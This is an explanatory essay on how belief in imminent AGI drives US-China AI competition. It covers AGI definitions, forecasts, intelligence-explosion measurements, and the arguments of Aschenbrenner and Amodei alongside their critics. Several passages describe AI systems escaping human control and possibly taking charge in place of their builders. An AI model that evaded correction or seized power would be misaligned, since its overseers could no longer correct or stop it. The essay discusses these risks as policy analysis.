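# How belief in transformative AGI fuels the great-power AI race

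## What AGI is said to change, and how that becomes a race

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that does most cognitive work at least as well as skilled humans. The heads of several leading AI companies expect it within a few years. Some politicians and advisers in Washington think the United States must have it before China does, because they expect it to change the world quickly and give lasting power to whoever builds it first. Others expect the same upheaval but conclude that nobody should hurry. Both camps use the same few terms, and much of their disagreement is about what those terms mean.

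### What counts as AGI

There is no agreed definition of AGI, and the proposed ones differ widely. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines it as AI with the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Hendrycks and colleagues took ten broad abilities, including reasoning and memory, from an established psychological model of human cognition, weighted them equally, and adapted the tests that psychologists give to people. A score of 100% means AGI. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, scored 27%. GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57%, with zero for long-term memory storage, the ability to keep learning new information. Both models are old by now, so their scores mainly show how the measure works. The paper's target is "human-level AI, not economy-level AI", and Hendrycks and colleagues warn that the score does not directly predict automation.

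The Forecasting Research Institute uses a much stricter definition in its polls of LEAP, a panel of experts and superforecasters (people with unusually good records at prediction). According to Lee (2026) in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, it defines AGI as a system that outperforms top-decile experts in 90% of non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost of a human.

A machine that matched a well-educated adult in every respect would be astonishing, but it might still be bad at designing chips. The case for a race needs something like a machine that passed the LEAP test, or its successors, which could staff laboratories, ministries and military planning offices with better workers than any state now employs. A politician who hears that "AGI" is two years off cannot tell which of the two machines the speaker means, and the speaker may mean neither. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind,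 has proposed a test that very few well-educated adults would pass. His Einstein Test would train a system only on what people knew by 1911 and see whether it derives general relativity on its own, as the Free Press Journal reported in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (2026).

Even the careful definitions of AGI have problems. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) acknowledges that the well-educated-adult standard draws on a century of test construction, but objects that it leaves open whether performing when prompted is enough. This would matter to a defence ministry, which would want to know whether the system can carry out a long operation unaided. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) argues that human cognition is not general in any meaningful way, so it rejects the human standard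 altogether and favours measuring how quickly a system adapts to new tasks.

Transformative AI means AI that changes society on the scale of the industrial revolution, whether or not it resembles a human mind. A set of systems with large gaps in their abilities could qualify if they sped up science and industry enough.

Superintelligence is AI far more capable than humans at nearly all cognitive work. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, suggest that it might be as far above people as people are above frogs or fieldmice. The argument about racing concerns this kind of AI. The word has recently become confusing because President Trump signed an executive order on 29 September 2026 that directs federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The legal meaning has not changed, as Arnold &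 Porter explain in *What's In A Name?* (2026), so a federal notice about Super Intelligence may concern ordinary software.

### From AGI to world domination

The step from AGI to superintelligence might take decades, or it might happen very quickly through an intelligence explosion, a rapid rise in AI capability caused by AI systems improving AI. Once AI systems can do a good share of AI research, they help build better systems, which then do more and better research on the next generation. Rendall and colleagues describe similar loops in hardware, where AI could improve both chip design and the capacity to make chips at scale.

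Nobody knows whether such a loop would keep accelerating. In *My AI Opinions*, on Astral Codex Ten, the blogger Scott Alexander explains that AI progress depends on both research talent and computing power, and no one has observed what happens when there is far more research talent than the available computing power can support. A shortage of chips might or might not stall the loop.

Measurements now show something like the early part of such an explosion. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks examining how Anthropic, a leading American AI company, uses its own models in research. According to The Indian Express in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models have risen since October 2025 at an estimated 1.9 times their earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), and METR attributes most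 of the acceleration to AI. A near-doubling is still far short of an explosion, and human researchers remain in charge of the work. Outsiders cannot check much of this, because the benchmark index is Anthropic's own and, as METR discloses in the *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

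The idea that fast progress could lead to world power comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, he coined the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead, in technology and other respects, large enough to achieve "complete world domination". A country with the best laboratories and the strongest army would still lack this advantage if other countries could refuse its demands. Dan Wang, who writes on Chinese technology, describes two ways a superintelligence might provide it, in a letter quoted by Sam Roggeveen in the Lowy Institute's *Is the development of AI really a "race"?* The superintelligence might produce cyber weapons that cripple an enemy's command and control, or it might improve itself until the lab or state in charge of it had a scientific lead that nobody could close.

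Advocates of racing seldom use Bostrom's phrase. Mateusz, who wrote at the research group Convergence Analysis, finds the same idea in two influential essays from 2024. Leopold Aschenbrenner, formerly of OpenAI, wrote of "decisive economic and military advantage", and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, of "robust military superiority". The phrases are not quite equivalent, since a state can be militarily superior and still unable to dominate everyone else.

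### Two frames

A frame is a description that determines what kind of issue something is, and therefore who should deal with it and how. A new chemical plant is a matter for the economics ministry if it is described as an employer, but for inspectors if it is described as a hazard. Scholars of international relations draw a related distinction between high politics, which concerns survival and national security, and low politics, which concerns trade and technical cooperation. Max (2025), in *High vs. Low AGI*, follows the political scientist Casier in holding that issues become high or low politics through the way leaders talk about them, not by nature, though some issues lend themselves to this more than others. Scholars use the term securitisation for when leaders present something as an existential threat to justify emergency measures outside the normal rules. It succeeds only if the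 audience accepts the threat.

The race frame describes AI as a contest between states that one of them will win. Roggeveen of the Lowy Institute points out that the metaphor implies a finish line, a loser and even a decisive edge for the winner. In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order against state-level AI laws. The order states that the United States is "in a race with adversaries for supremacy" and that its AI companies must therefore be free of "cumbersome regulation" (Federal Register, 2025). A year earlier the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), a bipartisan body that advises Congress, had recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to reach AGI first.

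In the risk frame, advanced AI is a possible catastrophe for everyone, whoever builds it. The main worry is loss of control, where humans can no longer correct or stop AI systems. On this view, the builder's nationality matters much less than whether anyone knows how to build such AI safely.

Both frames place AI in high politics, as a matter of survival. People who use them disagree about whether the threat comes from a rival state or from AI itself. A listener convinced by one camp that survival is at stake may then accept the other camp's remedy.

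### Five premises

Nobody gets from "AGI is coming" to "we must race" in one step. The inference needs five claims:

1. AGI is near.
2. Its effects will be vast.
3. The first country to have it gains lasting dominance.
4. The rival is trying for it.
5. The builder can control it.

Advocates rarely defend all of these assumptions. Mateusz complains that debate usually goes straight to whether America should race and leaves them in the background. Yet the case for racing weakens if any one of them fails. If AGI is fifty years off, a crash programme now is a waste of money. If its effects are modest, AI is one more industry in which countries compete. If the lead is short, coming second is tolerable, as it was for the Soviet Union with the atomic bomb. If the rival is not trying to build AGI, the front-runner can take its time, and a crash programme might start the race it was meant to win.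 And if the builder cannot control the system, building it first brings no advantage. Mateusz also identifies a value judgement that the list leaves implicit, that American dominance would be good, which readers in India or Brazil might not accept.

People who use the race frame and people who use the risk frame agree that AGI is near and that its effects will be vast, but this agreement doesn't settle whether to speed up or slow down. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) of the AI Futures Project expect that in 2027 a company will probably have an AI so good at research that the company would rather lose all its human researchers than the AI. They conclude that the industry should pause or slow down substantially, because companies are not on track to make such a system safe. They add that China could probably steal the training recipe. An advocate of racing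 could use the same forecast and the same worry about theft to argue for more secrecy and more speed.

The two sides disagree about dominance, the rival's intentions and control. They are closer on dominance than one might expect, because many who fear catastrophe accept that a superintelligence could rule the world and doubt only that its makers would rule it. Rendall and colleagues write that a state with a decisive advantage might end the anarchy among nations and put itself in charge, but that a system that escaped control might take charge instead.

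People can believe that AGI is close and enormously important and still reject racing, for different reasons. Wang says he is sceptical only of the decisive strategic advantage, not of AI itself, because he expects Chinese labs to follow closely behind American ones. Rendall and colleagues do not think China is yet determined to race to superintelligence, and they fear that a race could end in American defeat, war or loss of control. Lifland and colleagues worry mainly about loss of control. But people can also take that risk seriously and still want to race, because they think a careful country should reach AGI before a careless one.

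Outside the two camps, many people doubt that the effects will be vast. AI researchers tend to expect a great deal. In a 2023 survey that Rendall and colleagues cite, more than half gave at least even odds that technological progress would become over ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming humans at most tasks. Economists tend to expect less. Ezra Karger and colleagues put three scenarios of AI progress to 69 economists, 52 AI specialists and policy experts, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. Even in the scenario of rapid progress, only the AI industry insiders expected growth above 4% a year, according to Klement on Investing's *How fast is AI going to develop?* Growth of 4% would be very good for a rich country, but many countries have grown that fast without becoming globally dominant. Part of the difference comes from diffusion, the spread of a technology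 through an economy after its invention. Alexander, on Astral Codex Ten, takes AGI seriously but gives only even odds that less than ten years will pass between AI being able to do 90% of knowledge jobs and actually doing half of them.

The belief that AGI is near is no longer a fringe view. Hassabis said in December 2025 that AGI could be five to ten years away. By October 2026 he had cut that to two or three, according to Tom's Guide in *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*, though he also admits to using some urgent language to make governments pay attention. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts and found that superforecasters had expected much too little progress, AI experts too little, and company leaders only slightly too much. This supports the leaders' short-range judgement but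 does not settle when AGI will arrive. Cybernews polled a small sample of 103 AI researchers in October. Playtech reports in *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* that 22.3% of them think AGI already exists and another 24.3% expect it within two years, yet 52.4% believe it requires a fundamental breakthrough. In June Alexander gave a 25% chance of AI that could do 90% of knowledge jobs by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. Lee reports that the LEAP panel's median date for AGI is 2050, assuming it arrives before 2100. Different definitions explain some of this spread, but not all of it. Lifland and colleagues give a 35 to 65% chance that AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks will exist before 2028, which is a stricter test of ability than LEAP's with a date some twenty years earlier. The LEAP panel answered in April and May, months before METR published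 its findings on Anthropic, so its members may have changed their forecasts since.

As the belief spreads, people who warn of catastrophe and people who call for a race will both tell governments that AGI is close and will change everything. How governments will respond is much less certain. The warnings may restrain the race, as most of the people who give them intend, or they may become the best argument of those who advocate it.

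## The argument that belief in AGI feeds the race

Critics argue that talk of AGI has pushed Washington from industrial policy towards a contest for supremacy. A government that sees AI as a promising industry will want its companies to do well, but one that expects a single machine to decide who rules the world will want to own that machine and will tolerate a great deal to get it. Critics also argue that people who warn of catastrophe contributed to this shift, though most of them intended the opposite. They spent years persuading officials that AGI was near and immensely powerful, and an official who believes both may conclude that building it is dangerous but letting China build it would be worse.

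### From belief to race

Belief in AGI makes the race seem more worth winning. In 2024 Aschenbrenner wrote that in the race to AGI "the free world's very survival will be at stake". *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) says this passage captures the essence of the case for racing. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google head Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, wrote that a state with sole possession of superintelligence "might be as overwhelming as the Conquistadors were to the ...". *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) collects many such statements.

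The worse coming second looks, the more risk of catastrophe seems acceptable to avoid it. Suppose a crash programme lowers the chance of coming second by q and raises the chance of a catastrophe by p. If S is the harm of coming second and C the harm of a catastrophe, the programme is worthwhile only when q × S is greater than p × C. For someone who thinks coming second is a hundredth as bad as a catastrophe, q has to be more than a hundred times p, so a single extra percentage point of catastrophe risk rules the programme out. Someone who expects the winner to rule for ever might think coming second is half as bad as a catastrophe. That person would accept ten extra points of catastrophe risk to cut the chance of coming second by more than twenty points, although the technology is equally dangerous in both cases.

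Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang themselves feared that officials might "tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control" rather than fall behind a rival. Rendall and colleagues quote this passage.

Predictions of AGI usually come with a date, and a near date leaves little time to negotiate. Amodei wrote that a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could exist as soon as 2026 or 2027. Aschenbrenner thought that "a lead of mere months could be decisive". Anthropic told investors, in a pitch that Amadori and colleagues also quote, that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up" afterwards. Arms-control treaties take years to negotiate, so a minister who expects AGI within eighteen months is unlikely to start on one.

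In *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, O'Sullivan notes that forecasters have been promising human-level AI within a couple of decades since the mid-twentieth century. He suspects they choose this timeframe because it is near enough to justify investment now but too distant for anyone to have to answer for the forecast. This fits older forecasts better than current ones, many of which fall due within this decade. Todd scored recent forecasts and found that company leaders had been only slightly too bold.

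AGI gives governments an end point to aim for, which their other goals for AI, such as faster growth, better medicine and safer networks, do not have. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the tech industry, calls AGI "the argument to end all other arguments", because a milestone so absolute takes priority over every other aim. One of its examples is Schmidt, who played down the climate costs of AI by arguing that people are not set up to cooperate on climate change, so AGI has the best chance of solving it. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* reports that by January 2025, when Axios interviewed President Biden's senior officials, every conversation came back to the need to beat China to AI, and nothing else mattered.

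Writers in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, object that the race has no finish line. They argue that armed forces keep accumulating dangerous AI capabilities and that competitors quickly copy what the leader knows. Anyone who expects an intelligence explosion can reply that the explosion would be the finish line. The objection therefore depends on whether a lead can become permanent.

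People also excuse things in an emergency that they would not excuse in ordinary competition. The original Manhattan Project was a secret wartime effort to build a weapon. The USCC wanted its AGI version to be "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" the technology, which makes racing part of the programme's purpose. Companies have cited the same emergency in smaller requests for energy infrastructure, fewer state laws and access to copyrighted data, and OpenAI has warned that otherwise "America loses, as does the success of democratic AI". Newport, in *Superintelligence is a fairy tale but chasing it can still cause harm*, thinks superintelligence is a fantasy but worries about people who believe in it, because anyone who thinks humanity's fate depends on winning will care less about the damage done on the way.

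AI Impacts, a research group that studies where AI is heading, points out a gap in this reasoning. Many people may be building AI as fast as they can by mistake, when going fast is not their best selfish strategy. This matters because "we have to win" serves as an excuse both for imposing large risks on other people and for not trying to coordinate with competitors, whom everyone presumes to be immovably committed. Both excuses hold only if going fast really is the best selfish strategy, and the fact that people are doing it doesn't show that it is.

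Finally, belief in AGI changes how one country interprets another's ordinary behaviour. In 2017 China's State Council published a plan to become a world leader in AI by 2030. Governments write such plans for many industries, but an article sponsored by the American defence contractor Booz Allen described the United States as "at the precipice of another defining moment in history". Also in 2017, according to Transformer, Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that his company needed billions in government money to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch.

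A country would need chips, electricity, engineers and data to build AGI, but it would also need them if it only wanted better factories and hospitals. Someone who already assumes that Beijing is after AGI can treat every new data centre as evidence, and it is hard to think of anything China might build that would weaken the assumption. AI is also much harder to count than planes or missiles, as Rendall and colleagues observe, so two governments can look at the same facts and disagree about who is ahead. This is how a security dilemma starts, in which one state makes itself safer in ways that make another less safe and provoke it to respond. China may have had no intention of racing until the United States prepared to beat it. According to Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging*, experts at Cambridge University's AI & Geopolitics Project object to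 the race frame mainly because it can bring about the race it describes, and less because it may be inaccurate.

Each of these steps is plausible, but the evidence for them is mostly quotations, which show that someone made an argument but not that it persuaded anyone. For example, the official who heard Altman's story about a Chinese AGI project did not believe it.

### Borrowed ideas

Members of the risk community, the researchers, funders and advocates whose main concern is catastrophe from advanced AI, disagree about racing. According to Transformer, three of their ideas became popular in Washington after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022: that AGI would come soon ("short timelines"), that it would come suddenly ("fast takeoff"), and that whoever had it first would gain a decisive strategic advantage.

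The literature on AI catastrophe mostly treated fast takeoff and decisive advantage as reasons for caution. If takeoff is fast, humans may get no second chance to correct a badly designed system, and if a decisive advantage is possible, the system itself might seize it. The same arguments become reasons for haste when the feared actor is China rather than the AI. Paul Triolo, who follows technology policy in the United States and China, notes in The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* that Bostrom was not writing about great-power competition when he raised the idea of a decisive advantage.

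Triolo traces the same path for a fourth idea, compute governance, which is the proposal to control AI by controlling the chips it runs on. People working on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what humans intend, popularised it as a way to keep dangerous AI from anyone who might misuse it. Miles Brundage, Shahar Avin and Jack Clark explored it in a 2018 report on malicious uses of AI. Triolo writes that in 2021 and 2022, think tanks and officials with ties to the same funders helped narrow the concern from misuse in general to China. In October 2022, the Biden administration imposed sweeping controls on chip exports to China.

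The taxonomy of Amadori and colleagues helps explain why these ideas spread so easily. It sorts expert opinion into three doctrines. The dominance doctrine broadly matches the race frame, and the extinction doctrine broadly matches the risk frame. The replacement doctrine holds that AI will take over much human work without overturning the economy or the balance of power. The dominance and extinction doctrines differ mainly on whether AI can be controlled, so a politician who accepts all of the extinction doctrine except its pessimism about control ends up with the dominance doctrine, even if he has never met anyone who believes in it.

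Alarmed experts also made claims about AI's power more credible. A scientist with nothing to sell who says that AI could kill everyone is harder to dismiss than a chief executive who says that his product will change the world. In 2023 many leading researchers, many of them independent of industry, signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority". They were asking for caution, but they also signalled to defence ministries that serious people considered AI comparable to nuclear weapons.

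The AI Now Institute goes further and claims that the people most vocal about existential risk have done as much as anyone to speed up the industry. It compares this to the Streisand effect, in which trying to suppress something draws attention to it. The source it gives for this very large claim is an interview with the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton about why the technology now scares him. Many of the investors who have put hundreds of billions of dollars into AI surely did so for the profits.

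### A myth or a fiction

People who argue that belief in AGI feeds the race disagree about whether AGI is real, so they recommend different responses. Some think that there is nothing to race towards and that governments should attend to the AI that exists. They see boosters and doomers as upholding the same myth, since both describe a supremely capable machine and differ only on whether to look forward to it. Jon Lindsay, who teaches cybersecurity and international affairs at Georgia Tech, compares talk of AGI to religious prophecy. In *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology* (2025), he argues that dreams of paradise and nightmares of apocalypse both help sell AI products and policies, and that defence contractors gain from the prospect of a Chinese victory. AI companies can gain from the fear of AI itself, because safety rules make it harder for newcomers to compete.

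These sceptics disagree about how the myth affects policy. Mueller's *The Myth of AGI* finds three linked fallacies beneath the doom scenarios, and *Did AGI write this paper* (2024), from his Internet Governance Project, argues that belief in an omnipotent AGI creates a climate of fear that leads to overregulation and centralised control. The AI Now Institute says the belief gives governments an excuse to do nothing. Both may be right about different governments. But if the same belief can produce both too much regulation and too little, it is a poor guide to what a particular government will do, and something else, such as lobbying or fear of China, must be determining the policy.

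Belsunces Gonçalves (2025), in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, tries to explain why the belief survives its failed predictions. Ordinary hype is short-lived, because the product arrives and disappoints. What he calls deep hype promises to transform civilisation at some undefined future point, so nobody can check it now, and money and attention keep coming. The promise rests on "sociotechnical fictions", imagined technologies that people take seriously because they come with the authority of science. This is a good account of how a false belief about AGI could last, but a true belief might look much the same until the technology arrived.

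Lindsay is bolder and puts the chance of AGI by 2027, 2030 or even 2041 at about zero. But he defines AGI as a single system that exceeds humans in every area, and the case for racing doesn't require one. A collection of systems that automated weapons research, for instance, could be enough. He also says that Henry Kissinger's last book, written with Schmidt and others, contradicts itself so thoroughly that any policy could follow from it. Some of the passages he cites do look contradictory. But in another, Kissinger and his co-authors write that humanity will either lose control of the race or suffer under its victor, and they present these as alternatives, so the passage doesn't contradict itself.

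AI Now's empirical evidence is a survey of nearly five hundred AI researchers, 76% of whom thought that scaling up current methods was unlikely to yield AGI. It dates from early 2025, well before METR measured how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. The Strategic Computing Initiative of the 1980s is more durable evidence. The Reagan administration spent a billion dollars on it because it hoped for new military capabilities and feared that Japan would dominate AI, and the program failed to meet its own goals. So even a mistaken belief that machine intelligence is imminent can feed a race. In that case the cost was mostly money. If AGI is a myth, a race with China might do more harm, because two nuclear powers would be frightening each other over nothing, but nobody would lose control of a superintelligence.

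Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge professor who works on the risks of frontier AI, takes AGI seriously but calls the US-China race a fiction. His 2025 paper *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, as quoted by Rendall and colleagues, concludes that the story of China racing the United States to superintelligence to gain lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". He grants, in a passage quoted by Amadori and colleagues, that AI might at some point enable the leader to consolidate its advantage indefinitely. In his view, the fiction is that a contest for this advantage is already under way, and the danger is that people who believe in the contest will bring it about. Writing with Kristy Loke in The Wire China, he says that the real race to AGI is between American companies, which use the spectre of Chinese AGI as justification.

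If Ó hÉigeartaigh is right, the remedy is to describe China accurately and cooperate with it on the risks, not to stop talking about AGI. His case depends on what Beijing is doing, which is hard for outsiders to establish. It also has less independent support than the number of articles suggests, because Transformer based much of its account on a paper he co-wrote, and Rendall and colleagues rely on him for the same point.

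Triolo also takes AGI seriously, and he worries about war. As companies approach something like AGI, neither government will know how close the other is, and each may consider attacking the other's data centres with malware or missiles. TSMC, in Taiwan, makes the advanced chips that American companies use. Triolo argues that if Beijing came to believe those companies were close to AGI, it might act against Taiwan when it otherwise would not have considered doing so. For this to happen, Chinese leaders would have to believe as firmly as the Americans do that AGI would give a decisive advantage. Triolo thinks officials in Beijing know of the idea but have probably not thought through what it implies.

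### Second thoughts and replies

Some of the sharpest criticism comes from the risk community. Transformer's main funder, Coefficient Giving, also funded two of the think tanks that, by Transformer's account, shaped the Biden administration's thinking on AI and China. *Counter considerations on AI arms races*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, coins the term "DSA-AI" for AI that could deliver a decisive strategic advantage, on the grounds that the promise of this particular kind of AI fuels the arms race. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue from the racers' own premises that the race is extremely dangerous for whoever is winning it. If superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage, and states put survival first, then a rival has every reason to stop the front-runner by force.

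Others in the community object to AGI realism, the view that AGI is near and decisive, so democracies must build it first and safely. They point out that the United States lost in Afghanistan despite overwhelming technological superiority, and argue that most wars are limited wars in which political will matters more than equipment. They also deny that all of AI had to become a security issue. In their view, governments could have singled out the most dangerous capabilities, much as they learned to distinguish between kinds of nuclear weapons.

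The USCC's recommendation in November 2024 set off a painful argument among effective altruists, members of a philanthropic movement that has put a lot of money into AI safety. Some thought the movement had been careless and had helped bring the recommendation about. A less sympathetic commenter said that people who spend years announcing that superintelligence is imminent and immensely powerful shouldn't be surprised when somebody ignores the warning and tries to build it first. Another said the announcement was probably true and asked whether the alternative had been to lie.

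The simplest reply to the charge is that misusing an idea does not make it false. Physicists who thought in 1939 that a nuclear chain reaction was possible were right, whatever governments did with it afterwards. If AGI is close and could confer dominance, officials would probably have worked this out before long, and silence would only have deprived them of the warnings. The reply works better against the sceptics than against Ó hÉigeartaigh and Triolo, who do not ask anyone to keep quiet about AGI. They object to the added claim that China is racing for it and that one side must win.

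The risk community was already writing about the problem in 2016, when Stuart Armstrong, Bostrom and Carl Shulman published a model of how a race could lead developers to skimp on safety. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) examined the dangers of the race narrative separately from the dangers of an actual race, including cut corners on safety and a greater risk of conflict. They considered what researchers could do in response and looked for ways to describe AI that would encourage collaboration. They also acknowledged that talk of a race had some basis, since companies were competing for a small pool of talent and China had announced its ambitions.

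These early warnings make it unfair to call the risk community naive about racing, but they also support the charge that belief in AGI feeds the race, because warning against race rhetoric only makes sense if rhetoric can influence what states do. Foreseeing the danger also did little to prevent support for the race. In 2017 Amodei warned that a race between the United States and China could "create the perfect storm for safety catastrophes to happen", but by 2025, Triolo writes, he had become a staunch proponent of winning it.

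The strongest reply to the charge is that the race frame does not depend on belief in AGI. Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate in 2018 that restricting facial recognition would mean falling behind Chinese companies, an argument that required no belief in superintelligence. In the Trump administration, where opinions on AGI were divided, the White House adviser Sriram Krishnan called the idea that it is imminent "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong". Yet the administration kept the language of the race, and some of its officials redefined winning as getting the world to run on American technology.

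That redefinition suggests a narrower charge that is easier to defend. Belief in AGI may shape the rivalry more than it creates it. Officials who expected AGI soon tried to cut China off from advanced chips because they thought even a short lead might be decisive. Those who did not expect it could see selling chips to China as a way to win, since Chinese AI would then depend on American hardware. The US government has since allowed Nvidia to ship its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions, which would make little sense if it thought the first country to reach AGI would rule the world.

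## The argument for reaching AGI first

Some of the most influential advocates of racing share most of the risk community's fears, and they want the United States to build AGI first partly because of those fears. Leopold Aschenbrenner named this view "AGI realism" in *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page series of essays he self-published in June 2024. He has since started a hedge fund that invests in AI, and by his own account he was betting heavily on the chipmaker Nvidia in early 2023, so his financial stake in his forecasts predates the essays.

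The last essay, *Parting Thoughts*, lists three tenets of AGI realism: superintelligence is a matter of national security, America must lead, and "we need to not screw it up". Aschenbrenner contrasts this view with two camps he considers unserious. He credits the "doomers" with seeing AGI coming, but thinks they ignore the threat from authoritarian states and propose unworkable policies such as an indefinite pause. The "e/accs", or effective accelerationists, want progress as fast as possible. He says they can deny the risks only because they don't really believe in AGI and expect little more than good chatbots.

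### From trend lines to a government project

The argument starts with a forecast in *From GPT-4 to AGI*. Aschenbrenner estimates that the computing power used to train leading models had grown about threefold a year, and that better algorithms had made each unit of computing about three times as productive each year. Together, these multiply what he calls effective compute by about ten each year. He adds the gains from "unhobbling", or removing obvious handicaps, for example by letting a model use tools or reason step by step. Between 2019 and 2023, these gains took OpenAI's models from GPT-2, which he compares to a preschooler, to GPT-4, which he compares to a smart high-schooler. He thought a second jump of that size by the end of 2027 could well produce models able to do an AI researcher's job.

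For this to happen, the trends must hold and a model that does well in exams must also be able to do research. The trends alone, at a factor of ten a year, give a 10,000-fold increase over four years, but Aschenbrenner expects about 100,000, so either chips or algorithms have to improve faster than before. He admits that developers were running out of internet text to train on and would need new methods. Dubach (2026), in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, checked the predictions against events up to May 2026 and found that the technical ones had mostly held.

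The next step is to use these models for AI research. *From AGI to Superintelligence* estimates how many of them there would be. Suppose a company has 30 million chips that each cost a dollar an hour to run. At the 2024 price of OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, a dollar bought about 33,000 tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write, so the chips would produce about a trillion tokens an hour. If a person thinks at 100 tokens a minute, that matches the output of roughly 170 million people. Aschenbrenner rounds this up to 200 million and reserves half the chips for experiments, which leaves 100 million automated researchers, compared with a few hundred people at a leading lab. They would need to speed up algorithmic progress only tenfold to make a decade's worth in a year.

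Even a tenfold speedup may be too optimistic. Aschenbrenner considers the shortage of computing power for experiments the most serious obstacle, but argues that automated researchers would choose experiments better and make fewer mistakes. The counterargument he finds most compelling came from his friend James Bradbury, who argued that tens of thousands of academics already work on machine learning yet contribute surprisingly little to progress at the leading labs. This may be because academics lack the labs' chips, but that would suggest chips matter more than researchers.

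Partial automation also helps less than one might expect, because the work that remains for humans limits the overall pace. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that AI was doing 90% of the programming for Anthropic's products by January 2026, yet METR later estimated that progress there had not quite doubled in speed. Aschenbrenner allowed for this and guessed that it would delay the intelligence explosion by a couple of years.

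Ideas also get harder to find. Aschenbrenner answers that algorithms improved about a hundredfold in four years while the research effort at a leading lab grew perhaps tenfold. Algorithms that are a hundred times better could let the same chips run a hundred times as many automated researchers. If the next hundredfold gain needs only ten times as many, progress would accelerate by itself. This depends heavily on his guess about the growth in research effort. If effort had also grown a hundredfold, automation would only maintain the old pace, though he thinks the initial boost would be enormous either way.

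*The Free World Must Prevail* uses the Gulf War of 1991 to show what a technological lead could do in war. Iraq had the fourth-largest army in the world and plenty of time to dig in, but an American-led coalition with weapons twenty to thirty years more advanced destroyed it in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition lost 31 tanks and Iraq lost over 3,000. Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. Each year of lead would then be worth at least ten ordinary years, so a lead of two or three years would equal the coalition's advantage over Iraq. He thinks such a lead would defeat even a nuclear power, because better sensors could find its submarines, swarms of tiny drones could sabotage its missiles, and automated factories could build thousands of interceptors for each missile that remained.

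Besides capable AI, this step requires the leader to design, test and mass-produce the weapons before its rival catches up. An attack on a nuclear arsenal has to be almost perfect, since a few surviving missiles could still destroy several cities. The rival also has to hold off attacking while this happens, but Aschenbrenner himself expects "tremendous" incentives to strike first.

In 2024 he wrote about what China would do if it "wakes up" to AGI, and proposed planning on the assumption that it would. He did not claim that China was already racing to build it. In his view, China could compete by building faster and by stealing. It had added about as much electricity capacity in a decade as the United States has in total. He thought security at American labs was so poor that China could easily take their most valuable algorithms, which someone could explain in an hour-long call.

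Finally, the argument depends on a Chinese victory being much worse than an American one. Aschenbrenner fears that superintelligence could make a dictatorship permanent, because robotic soldiers and police would never rebel. He says he favours democracy because he does not know what the right values are, and he wants a society that can correct its mistakes. He admits that he does not know what Beijing intends. *China won't win the AI race*, a post on LessWrong, asks whether the world would become less authoritarian if another country used AI to dominate it.

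Aschenbrenner concludes from this that the government will take charge. In *The Project* he compares AI in 2024 to Covid in February 2020. Almost nobody in power took the virus seriously then, but within weeks Congress spent over 10% of GDP. He expected frightening demonstrations of AI to prompt a similar response, and some form of state AGI project to be under way by 2027 or 2028. The labs might merge "voluntarily" into a joint venture that worked with the Pentagon much as Boeing does, with a few hundred researchers in a secure facility, so outright nationalisation would not be necessary.

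Aschenbrenner says his main claim here is descriptive, but in the same essay he also recommends the project, calling it the only sane option. *Against Aschenbrenner*, on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes the familiar objection that such a forecast helps bring about what it describes. It draws on the scholar Nathan Sears, who argued that states failed to eliminate the existential threats of the twentieth century because they put defending the nation ahead of protecting humanity. By May 2026 the forecast had had little such effect. Dubach found that most of the political predictions had not come true, though the project itself was not yet due.

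### Amodei's entente

Dario Amodei's October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* proposed an "entente" of democracies that would secure the AI supply chain, scale up quickly, and keep chips and chipmaking equipment from authoritarian states. The democracies would use AI to achieve military superiority (the "stick") and offer more and more countries a share in the benefits of powerful AI in exchange for supporting their strategy to promote democracy (the "carrot"). *Amodei's AI Plan To Democratize China*, in the Journal of Political Risk, identifies the plan's new elements as using AI's benefits to persuade autocracies to stop competing, and then using AI itself to defeat their censorship.

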